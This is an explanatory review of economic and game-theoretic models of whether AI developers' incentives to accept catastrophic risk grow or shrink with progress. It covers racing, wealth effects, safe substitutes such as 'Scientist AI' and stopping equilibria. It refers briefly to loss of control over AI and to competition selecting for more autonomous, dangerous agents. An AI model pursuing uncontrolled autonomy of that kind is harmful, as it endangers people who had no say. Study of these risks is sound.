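# Do incentives to build riskier AI systems rise or fall as the technology improves?

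## What the question asks

The companies and government projects that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often have to choose how much danger to accept in return for a more capable system or an earlier release. The danger is a very large-scale catastrophe, which could happen if, for example, developers lost control of a system or a system helped a small group make a biological weapon. A developer that takes the more dangerous option keeps most of the profit or power if things go well, but much of the harm falls on people who had no say if things go badly.

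Researchers disagree about whether the incentive to build riskier systems weakens, strengthens or stays about the same as AI improves. The answer matters for policy. If the incentive fades, the world has one dangerous period to get through, and restricting the technology to a few careful developers until then might be enough. If it grows, even careful developers have more reason to take risks with each advance.

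### A riskier system, and the incentive to build one

An AI system is riskier if it offers its builder more capability or speed than an available alternative, but also a higher chance of catastrophe. A powerful system therefore counts as riskier only if the same developer could have built a safer one or waited for one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the choice with two rival states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or build. If it builds, it picks either the most capable version its knowledge allows or a weaker version it understands better. Building the more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

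In AI, the riskier option is usually taken to be a system that acts on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that competition between laboratories and between countries selects for AI that is more autonomous and therefore more dangerous, and it considers whether another design, "Scientist AI", would be safer. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) calls what makes some advanced systems dangerous "property X", and finds some compelling arguments that developers will be drawn to systems with more of it. It also compares AI with power generation. A society worried about carbon can cap its total energy use or steer generators towards low-carbon sources, and perfect carbon capture would be the equivalent of a general method for making AI safe. The comparison is apt because an AI system is the riskier option only relative to other systems, just as a coal plant is the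 dirtier option only relative to other ways of making electricity.

The private incentive to build a riskier system is what the builder gains from that choice, minus the part of the danger that falls on the builder. It can be positive even if the builder dislikes danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take the remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. Such a firm can want a slower race and still have a strong private incentive to keep racing.

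### Wanting to build it and being able to

An incentive is a reason to build something, not the means to build it. The cost of entry is what a new actor must spend to reach a given level of dangerous capability, and it can keep out even actors with very strong motives. For example, a terrorist group may badly want a system that can design pathogens but have neither the specialised chips nor the engineers to train one. A rich laboratory may have the chips and engineers but decide that the next step is not worth the danger.

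Political scientists who study nuclear weapons have long worked with this distinction. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, tested explanations for whether a state runs a weapons programme and, separately, whether it possesses weapons. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, found that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology from more advanced states are an important determinant of which states get the bomb, which supports a supply-based explanation. But a review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, covers technical capability and demand separately and reports gaps in both literatures. Researchers lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power relates to weapons, and serious gaps remain in explaining why states want weapons. The nuclear record therefore gives good grounds for thinking that ability matters, but it does not show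 that motive can be left out.

Non-proliferation means limiting the number of actors that can build or obtain dangerous AI, by controlling chips, model weights or knowledge. (Model weights are the numbers that training produces; anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.) *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes motive from means. It argues that deterrence, meaning the threat that rivals will sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, "constrains the intent of superpowers", while non-proliferation limits what terrorists can do. It proposes tracking high-end chips, protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and having companies install safeguards that detect and block malicious use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds further measures, including limiting the public release of high-risk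 models and making models run only on specific hardware, so that a stolen copy is hard to use.

In AI policy the term usually refers to chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dates the beginnings of a de facto regime to the export controls of October 2022, which mainly aimed to limit the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build the most advanced chips. Knowledge is harder to restrict, because algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of information. Even if leading groups publish nothing, outsiders can learn from the open-source community's work, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts at perhaps several months behind the frontier, the highest level of capability that any developer has reached.

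All these measures make it harder to enter the field, but they don't directly change the incentive to take risks. A laboratory that already has its chips, weights and staff stands to gain as much from its next dangerous step after an export control as before it. Shutting out a rival has an indirect effect because it changes the competition among the remaining laboratories, but that effect depends on who the rival was and how close it was to entering. The calculation of when limiting the number of laboratories is enough comes later, because it depends on whether the incentive rises or falls.

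### Gain against hazard

Capability advances in steps, and at each step a developer can go on or stop. Suppose its present position, meaning everything it expects to earn or control from now on, is worth *V*. One more step would raise that value by a proportion *g*, so that a *g* of 0.3 is a gain of 30%. The step also carries a hazard *h*, the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet, and in a catastrophe the developer loses everything. It therefore survives with probability 1 − *h* and then holds (1 + *g*)*V*. A developer that cares about the average result takes the step as long as

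$$(1+g)(1-h) > 1,$$

which is the same as $g > h/(1-h)$. When the hazard is small, this comes to little more than asking whether *g* is larger than *h*: a hazard of 1% needs a gain of just over 1%. At higher hazards the bar climbs faster. A hazard of 10% needs a gain of about 11%, and a hazard of 50% needs the whole position to double in value.

The continuous form of this comparison comes from Fudenberg and Koh, whose model has two firms advancing the same dangerous technology. They set the marginal log profit, which is the proportional rate at which a firm's profit rises as its own technology advances, against the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. If the rival's technology stays where it is, the firm does better to continue as long as

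$$D_i \log \pi > \lambda,$$

where $\pi$ is its profit, $D_i$ the rate of change with respect to its own technology, and $\lambda$ the hazard rate.

This rule assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk as such. It also looks only one step ahead, which is safe if the gain stays below the hazard once it has dropped below it. Finally, it assumes that the danger comes from taking the step and ends when the developer stops. If a dangerous technology kept threatening everyone after development ended, stopping would reduce the danger less, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the rule would then have to change. Counting the danger step by step seems right because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) might be harmless and a later, more powerful system might not be.

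Stated precisely, the question about incentives is how *g* changes relative to *h* as the frontier advances. The answer depends on both, because the incentive to push a technology further can grow even as each step makes it more dangerous, provided the gains rise faster than the danger.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. The first step offers a gain of 30% at a hazard of 10%, and the hazard grows by a tenth with each step, to 11%, then 12.1%. The rows differ only in how the gain changes from step to step.

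| Gain per step | Steps the developer takes | Chance of surviving them | Value of its position if it survives (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 30% a step | 3 | about 70% | 1.8 |
| Constant at 30% | 9 | about 23% | 10.6 |
| Grows by 20% a step | still going at step 12 | about 9% | about 2,300 |

If the gain from each step shrinks, the developer stops at the fourth step, where the gain is 10.3% and the hazard is 13.3%. If the gain is constant, the developer stops at the tenth step, where the hazard reaches 23.6% and a 30% gain is too small to justify the risk. If the gain grows, the developer stops only after step 24, when a single step carries a 90% chance of catastrophe and the chance of having avoided one until then is about one in a million.

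The last column shows why a sane developer would take these steps. After nine steps at a constant gain, it has a 23% chance of holding something worth 10.6 times what it started with, so its expected value is 2.4 times the starting value. The developer comes out ahead on average, but the rest of the world faces the same 77% chance of catastrophe and does not necessarily share the benefits.

A constant gain does not quite mean a constant incentive, because the hazard in the middle row is still rising. If the hazard also stayed at 10%, each step would look as attractive as the one before and the developer would never stop. The chance of survival would fall below 10% by step 22 and keep falling towards zero.

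### Three answers, and what they turn on

The first answer is that the incentive shrinks, because the gain falls relative to the hazard until a developer does better by stopping. The second is that it grows, because each advance raises the value of the next by more than it raises the danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) leans toward this second answer, arguing that the incentives to adopt and develop AI "will likely grow stronger over time", as working systems put more pressure on companies to use them and give states more reason to develop them. But that argument covers only the gain, *g*, and the incentive also depends on how the hazard, *h*, changes. The third answer is that gain and hazard move roughly together, so a developer willing to take this step will be willing to take the next.

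Whether incentives to build riskier systems rise or fall depends on four quantities. The most obvious is *g*, the value of the next gain, which depends on how much additional capability is worth to someone who already has a great deal of it.

The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's choice that falls on others and that the developer ignores. Even a company that expects to be destroyed in a catastrophe weighs only its own destruction, and it may not weigh all of that. Suppose the developer in the example counts only half of each hazard. With a constant gain, it takes 17 steps instead of 9, and survival drops from 23% to under 1%. With a shrinking gain, it takes only one extra step, and survival is still 61%. A shrinking gain therefore limits the damage that a developer can do by ignoring part of the hazard.

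Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason why a developer might disregard even a catastrophe that would ruin it. If the disaster hits every competitor equally, whoever causes it, then it lowers the payoffs from deploying first and from coming second by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is already racing and the winner takes nearly everything. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control of the technology exceeds the advantage of being first.

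The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely. Tan calls it the "alignment tax" and mainly means the delay, since testing slows a developer down while its rivals move. Avoiding this tax is part of what a developer gains by building a riskier system, so lowering the tax should weaken the incentive to do so. But a lower tax may reduce the total danger less than hoped, because people who feel better protected sometimes take bigger risks.

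The strength of competition here means how many rivals there are, how close they are, and how much a small lead is worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls a race more decisive when a small lead in performance produces a larger chance of victory, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter the market. But competition does not always increase danger, because liability, coordination and the rewards for reliable products can all alter the outcome (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

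## The case that the incentive shrinks

In the worked example, a developer whose gain shrinks by 30% a step stops at the fourth step, even without a law or treaty. There are four arguments that real developers are in that position or will get there. The most developed is that people who are already wealthy gain less from more wealth and lose more by dying. The others concern safe substitutes, the way a new technology matures, and a firm's interest in surviving once the danger is high.

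### Wealth and the value of survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should go on using an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a chance *h* of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

$$h \cdot v(c) < g, \qquad v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c},$$

where *c* is consumption per person, *u* is the well-being (economists say utility) that it brings, and *u′* is the extra utility from one more dollar. The quantity *v* is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. For the United States Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. At that value, a 10% rise in consumption justifies a hazard of at most 1.7%.

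The incentive shrinks because *v* rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to utility, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, and *v* goes up by one each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7. If γ is 2, *v* rises linearly with consumption, and utility has an upper limit.

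The choice of utility function makes a large difference. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and a hazard of 1% a year, so society should stop when *v* reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having grown 57% richer at a 4% risk. With γ at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a 2% risk. If the hazard is 2% a year, society should not start under any of these assumptions, because the value today's Americans place on their lives is already above the stopping point. Jones says he made up both hazard figures.

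A second version of the model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble, taken once when society adopts the AI. Suppose first that a successful AI brings growth of 10% a year for ever. With γ at 2, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Now suppose that success brings infinite consumption immediately. The acceptable risk rises only to 7.1%. This is the wealth argument at its most powerful, since it means that even an unlimited prize can't buy much more risk from people who are already comfortable. (With γ very close to 1, the same change moves the acceptable risk from 35% to 93%, so everything depends on utility having a limit.)

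Jones also found an important exception when AI extends life. If AI halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 and 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Longer life does not have diminishing returns in the way that consumption does, because getting richer raises the value of a year gained and a year lost equally. So a rich public may want the cures for cancer and heart disease that a developer promises as badly as a poor one would, and the wealth argument gives no reason to expect this part of the incentive to build riskier AI to fade.

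### Spending wealth on safety

The society in Jones's model can only go on or stop. In practice people can also pay to make a technology safer, and richer people can afford to pay more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who sets policy for the whole of society, who chooses in each period how much consumption to give up for safety. They write the hazard as

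$$h = k\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume, and *k* is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard if *x* stays the same. They also assume that β is larger than α, which means that society can reduce the hazard by holding its consumption level and putting all its new wealth into safety. If that were impossible, no policy could save it short of letting consumption fall to nothing.

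A poor planner spends nothing on safety, because consumption is too valuable and the future is not yet rich enough to be worth much sacrifice. The hazard therefore rises as technology improves. Later the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is about 65%. They chose the settings to produce today's hazard and the date of the peak, so neither is a result of the model. With these settings, their formula implies that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

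Whether civilisation can reach safety also depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough that its total over all future time is finite, and civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is eventually certain, even with the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour values above 1, citing macroeconomic estimates, and use 1.5.

Their model treats danger as state risk, which comes from a technology's existence. For example, as long as people know how to engineer pathogens, someone might. Under state risk, moving faster can be safer because society spends less time at each dangerous level and gets rich sooner. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But the danger may instead be transition risk, which comes from developing the next technology, so stopping development is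 safest. If development continues, speed has no fixed effect on transition risk. For example, if each new technology carries the same danger however quickly the next one follows, a society that develops them all faces the same total danger at any speed, unless policy responds.

AI probably carries both kinds of risk. A released model that can help design a pathogen is a continuing risk, while losing control of a new system during training is a transition risk. A developer that stops building new systems avoids only the transition risk.

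### A planner is not a competitor

Jones, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, works out what a society should do if a single planner counted everybody's losses. The obvious objection is that laboratories make these decisions, and a laboratory counts mainly its own losses. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms in a large enough market race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value.

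Consumers value extra money less as they grow richer, but a company may value the next billion dollars of profit as much as the last. In that case its *v* is 1, and Jones's condition reduces to comparing the gain with the hazard. Such a company would accept a hazard of nearly 10% for a 10% gain, while the average American would accept 1.7%. Growing richer doesn't make the company more cautious, so the gap can close only if wealthy people impose their own caution on companies through law, ownership or refusal to buy.

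Greater wealth may not automatically lead to more safety. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death should then be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. His central assumptions justify spending 15.8% of national output every year for a decade on reducing the danger from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. He concludes that actual spending is very likely too low. The demand for safety that the wealth argument predicts should therefore be huge already, but most of it has not turned into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result may weaken or even reverse if policy is bad enough for long enough.

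A draft paper by Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, takes on the objection directly by putting Jones's consumers into a race. Two teams choose how hard to push AI, and the team that gets furthest wins. The winner's choice sets the growth and the danger for both. The loser receives a fraction 1 − *b* of the winner's consumption, so *b* measures how badly the winner treats it. The team in front has a head start Δ, measured in the same units as AI use (years, in Jones's model), and it pushes just far enough that the other prefers losing to overtaking. With logarithmic utility this happens when

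$$v(c)=\frac{-\ln(1-b)}{1-e^{-h\Delta}}\approx\frac{b}{h\Delta}.$$

In the approximation on the right, *b* is roughly what the follower would gain by overtaking, and *h*Δ is the extra danger of doing so. As both teams become richer, *v* rises until overtaking isn't worth the danger, and they eventually stop racing.

They may stop very late. Currie assumes a 30% penalty for losing and a head start of 1.8, and uses Jones's figures for growth and hazard. The first row of race results below comes from his example, with survival figures of 25% and 67% (misprinted in the draft as 0.25% and 0.67%). The second row uses his formula for faster-diminishing utility, with γ = 2.

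| How fast utility diminishes | Who decides | Consumption grows by a factor of | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | Planner | 55 | 33% |
| Slowly (γ = 1) | Two racing teams | about 1 million | 75% |
| Fast (γ = 2) | Planner | 1.57 | 4% |
| Fast (γ = 2) | Two racing teams | 3.6 | 12% |

Racing makes things worse in both cases, but the racers accept less risk with γ at 2 than the planner does with γ at 1. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks that utility levels off, but it depends on the size of the lead. If the lead shrinks from 1.8 to 0.5, the same formula gives a 22% chance of catastrophe instead of 12%, and the chance approaches 100% as the teams draw level.

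The more serious doubt is about what the teams are racing for. In Currie's model they want consumption, and the loser still gets 70% as much as the winner. He based that figure on history, including the fact that Japan's output per head was about 77% of the American level by 1980. That comparison would not reassure a government that expects a defeated country to be occupied or destroyed, and Currie himself finds it hard to imagine the United States talking China out of a race by promising enough growth for everyone. He also expects that in a real race, rising danger would deter the follower more than shrinking rewards would, making the wealth effect secondary. When he lets the teams start with different incomes, the poorer one races harder because it has less to lose.

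### A safe system that does most of the job

The second argument requires only that a safer product be nearly as good as the riskier one, even if people still want more than they have. Suppose a safe system carries no danger and is worth a share *q* of what the riskier system would be worth to its builder. A developer that maximises its average payoff chooses the riskier system only if its hazard is below 1 − *q*. If the safe system is worth half as much, the developer will accept a hazard of almost 50%. If it is worth 90% as much, the developer will accept less than 10%, and at 99%, less than 1%. So if safe systems come to do nearly everything that people want done, the gain from building a dangerous one instead shrinks towards zero, even for a developer that cares only about itself.

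Scientist AI is the most fully described candidate for such a substitute. Bengio and co-authors propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an AI that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would estimate their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own. It could predict which of a thousand chemical compounds is most likely to work, or estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and a person or a separate program would decide what to do with the answer.

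A lot of the value people hope for from AI could come from advice. A drug company mostly wants to know which molecule to test, and would gain little from having the system run the company too. On this view, an autonomous agent is a dangerous way to get what a very good adviser could supply.

But many buyers want the work done for them, and they pay for agents because an agent replaces an employee, while an adviser still needs an employee to act on its advice. An adviser may also be easy to turn into an agent. A program that repeatedly queries an adviser for the action that would best achieve a goal, and then carries out that action, is already an agent of sorts. The builder of a Scientist AI would have to prevent customers from adding such a program, or accept that some of them will.

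The argument also depends on *q* rising. If agents improve as quickly as safe systems, *q* can stay at 90% forever, and a developer will be just as willing to run a 10% risk in ten years as it is today. If safe systems improve more slowly than agents, *q* falls and the incentive grows. Progress in AI shrinks the incentive only if safe systems improve faster, or if the things people want have a natural limit that both kinds of system can reach.

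Some wants have no such limit, because they are about doing better than somebody else. A trading firm needs a system that predicts prices slightly better or faster than its rivals' systems do. The same holds for an air force, or for a laboratory trying to release its next model first. A safe system that is 99% as useful as the riskier one in ordinary use could be of very little use to these buyers, since the remaining 1% may decide who wins. A safe substitute can therefore take away most of the market for dangerous systems and still leave the customers who are most willing to run risks. That would help, because fewer buyers means less money for building dangerous systems, but the incentive would remain for the customers who are left.

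Currie describes a different way safety can substitute for winning. In his second model, the leading team can discourage its rival from racing by spending more on safety, because the rival has less to fear from losing to a careful winner than to a reckless one. He imagines China agreeing not to race in return for extra safety measures in the United States. Such a bargain works only if the rival fears a catastrophe more than it fears the leader's victory.

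### After the break-in period

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn of the RAND Corporation argue that the risk from an AI capability is highest just after it appears. This is plausible because operators have not yet seen how the system fails and may trust it too much or too little, while rivals don't know what it can do and may prepare for the worst. With experience, engineers fix the common faults and other people build defences. After a few years, a system that was initially the riskier choice may not be noticeably riskier than the alternatives.

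If the same capability will come with less danger later, a developer has a reason to wait. Suppose a new capability adds 1 percentage point a year to the hazard when it appears, and this amount halves every year. The total added over time is about 1.4 percentage points, most of it in the first two years. A developer that lets someone else build the capability first, then builds the mature version two years later, avoids most of the danger that its own choice would have caused.

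However, new capabilities keep appearing while older ones mature. If two of this kind appear each year, the total hazard rises until old dangers fade as quickly as new ones arrive, then stays at about 2.9% a year. With four a year, it settles at 5.8%. Each capability gets safer, but the total falls only if new ones arrive more slowly or people get quicker at making new systems safe. People could easily get slower at this, because the engineers who would find the faults in this year's system are often busy with the next one.

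The incentive to wait also depends on how the danger fades. If it fades through private testing, a patient developer can wait without losing much. But if it fades only when large numbers of people use the system, some developer has to release first. A developer that holds back avoids causing a catastrophe but would still suffer one that struck everyone, and it gives up the profits of being early. The break-in argument is therefore better evidence about the hazard of a given system than about the incentive to build the next one.

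### When a selfish firm would rather stop

The fourth argument is that racing may be bad for the developer itself, which the earlier arguments don't require developers to believe. Grace (2026) argues informally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that, although people call AI development an arms race, going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. Fudenberg and Koh formalize this argument.

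In their two-firm model, each firm advances at a steady speed until it stops, and it can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a catastrophe depends on the leading firm's technology, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. If both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning their current profits. If only one stops, it loses ground to the other and the risk continues.

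The result comes from comparing the two rates introduced earlier, the marginal log profit and the hazard rate λ. Early on, the marginal log profit is higher, so a firm does better to continue whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the marginal log profit falls relative to the hazard rate as a firm advances, and that the two cross only once. After they cross, each firm prefers to stop if its rival also stops, but wants to avoid being the only one to stop.

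Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's reason to advance and may strengthen it. The last firm still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never started. So at least one of the two firms will get as far as a monopolist would before stopping, and possibly further.

The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it believed that its rival's technology would stay at its present level. That belief is optimistic, because a rival that doesn't advance can't reduce the firm's profits, but even a firm that holds it would find the next advance too dangerous at this point. If one firm stops there and the other sees it at once, the other now has a rival that really has stopped advancing, so it stops too. Each firm can work this out in advance and knows that stopping will end the whole race,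 so neither goes further.

In one of their examples the firms divide a prize that grows at a rate *p* with a firm's own technology, and *s* measures how sharply a lead increases a firm's share. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. The upper bound is then

$$\tau^R=\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\frac{p+s/2}{\lambda_0},$$

provided that the gain exceeds the hazard at the start. A steeper contest pushes the bound out, and a higher hazard pulls it in. That second effect is what the argument needs, because it means that as a technology turns out to be more dangerous, selfish firms stop earlier.

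Even if firms eventually stop, they may stop too late to avoid a catastrophe. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values (*p* = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4), the chance of reaching the upper bound without a catastrophe is 78% if a lead makes no difference to a firm's share. It falls to 22% with *s* = 1 and about 2% with *s* = 3. Even stopping where a monopolist would leaves only a 56% chance of avoiding a catastrophe when *s* = 1.

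The main objection to the argument is that Fudenberg and Koh assume, rather than show, that the gain falls relative to the hazard. They call the assumption fairly mild, and it does hold in many ordinary markets, where each improvement adds proportionally less to profit than the one before, but whether it holds for AI is the question in dispute. In the example above, the gain from a neck-and-neck advance never falls, and the firms stop only because the hazard grows. If the hazard also stayed constant (κ = 0), the firms would either stop immediately or, like the developer in the worked example, face no limit. If the gain grew faster than the hazard, the assumption would fail and the proof would give no stopping point.

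### Late news and distrust

The upper bound also depends on each firm seeing at once that the other has stopped. In reality, a laboratory can announce a halt and keep training in secret, and its rivals may take months to learn whether it stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that the news arrives after a random delay. The firm that stops first now falls behind for a while and remains exposed to the danger its rival is still creating. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by changing alone) in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain.

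In their worked case, though, the delay has to be very long. The hazard is twice the gain, and at that rate a catastrophe would arrive after one unit of time on average. The never-stopping equilibrium appears only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, long after the race would probably have ended. With faster news the firms stop, although each tries to stop second, and under some further conditions they overshoot the upper bound by an amount comparable to the delay. Delay alone seems a fairly weak objection when the danger is that extreme and each firm knows the other is rational.

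Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. The firms' behavior then falls into three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. The percentages in the table follow from their formulas for the same case, with news taking an average of two units of time to arrive.

| Trust | Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
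|---|---|---|
| Low | below about 9% | Nobody ever stops, and catastrophe is certain |
| Medium | about 9% to 17% | Two equilibria: rational firms stop immediately, or nobody stops |
| High | above about 17% | Rational firms can still stop immediately, and the chance that two of them race for ever has a limit, which falls as trust rises |

The thresholds look easy to meet. At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. The thresholds are low because the hazard in this case is so high that a firm has little to lose by stopping in the hope that its rival is sensible enough to stop too. Real developers will probably face a smaller hazard for some time. A firm then loses less by continuing, so it would want more assurance before it stopped.

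High trust also doesn't protect anyone from a rival that really is crazy. If each firm has a 90% chance of being rational, there is still a 19% chance that at least one of the two is crazy and never stops, and in this model that firm eventually causes the catastrophe alone.

Faster detection can even make matters worse. A firm that can quickly learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In the same case, when each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational, the equilibrium in which they stop together disappears once the detection delay falls below about 2.3 units of time. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when the delay is down to about 0.6 units, because a firm that stops first can then expect a quick response. An inspection scheme that shortened the delay, but not by enough, could leave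 two suspicious rivals worse off than no scheme at all.

A sane developer can also behave like the crazy type and keep going after everyone else would stop, if it sincerely believes the hazard is close to zero or thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction. Researchers disagree so widely about how dangerous advanced AI is that a laboratory that wants to stop has good reason to wonder whether its competitors see the same danger.

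## The case that the incentive grows

A developer competing with a rival can have a strong reason to take a dangerous step even if the step leaves it no better off than before. Suppose the rival is about to take a step with a 10% chance of a catastrophe for everyone, and the developer would lose 30% of its position by falling behind. If the developer holds back, it has a 90% chance of surviving with 70% of its position, an average of 63%. If it matches the rival with a system that adds another 10% risk, it has an 81% chance of keeping its whole position. The developer therefore does better by matching the rival, which raises the total risk of catastrophe from 10% to 19%.

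Progress could strengthen this pressure by enlarging the prize, making a small lead count for more, drawing in new rivals, or making each developer's advance increase the value of advancing for the others. Economists and political scientists have modelled all of these effects. But most of their models describe a race at one moment, so anyone who uses them to predict a growing incentive also has to explain why progress would make the race more dangerous.

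### Two teams and a lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled AI teams that skimp on safety to finish first. The two-team example below uses the version that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive as a limiting case of their own model.

The leading team is ahead in capability by Δ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety reduces performance, so a team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the higher score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. Enmity, η, measures how bad it is to lose. At η = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

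The team behind can always overtake by cutting its safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while accepting defeat is worth (1 − η)*s*. The laggard accepts defeat only if the second amount is at least as large, which requires *s* to be no more than Δ/η. The leader picks the safest level that still keeps the laggard from trying:

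$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right).$$

The chance of disaster is whatever is left over.

| Lead (Δ) | Losing is as bad as disaster (η = 1) | Half as bad (η = 0.5) | A quarter as bad (η = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The leader wins in every row except the last, but it has to be reckless to stay in front. Progress would make this race more dangerous if it narrowed the lead or made losing worse. Losing seems likely to become worse between hostile governments, since a country that loses a race for a decisive weapon may lose its independence, rather than just the sales at stake in a race for better office software.

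The effect of a lead also depends on the size of the safety tax. If full safety came to reduce performance by twice as much, a lead of 0.5 would count as only 0.25, and at η = 1 the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. Armstrong and colleagues also report that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill.

### When a small lead decides the race

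In the two-team case the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team with performance $k_i$ beats a team with performance $k_j$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_i-k_j)}},$$

where *m* is decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5, and 99% of the time if *m* is 50. As long as neither side knows the other's capability, the risk of disaster rises steadily with *m* once it is above zero. The reason is that cutting a corner is only tempting if it noticeably improves the odds of winning.

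Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest why decisiveness might rise over time. Early research tests ideas that may not work, so success depends only loosely on effort. Once the main steps are clear, more money and staff bring results more predictably. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then drastically increased its spending and went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

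The example fits the theory, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at the same time as certainty. It is hard to tell which sped up the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that decisiveness is difficult to quantify.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same curve but replaces 1/*m* with technological uncertainty. As uncertainty disappears, even the smallest advantage in capability guarantees a win. But the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, so greater decisiveness does not necessarily increase the incentive to build riskier systems.

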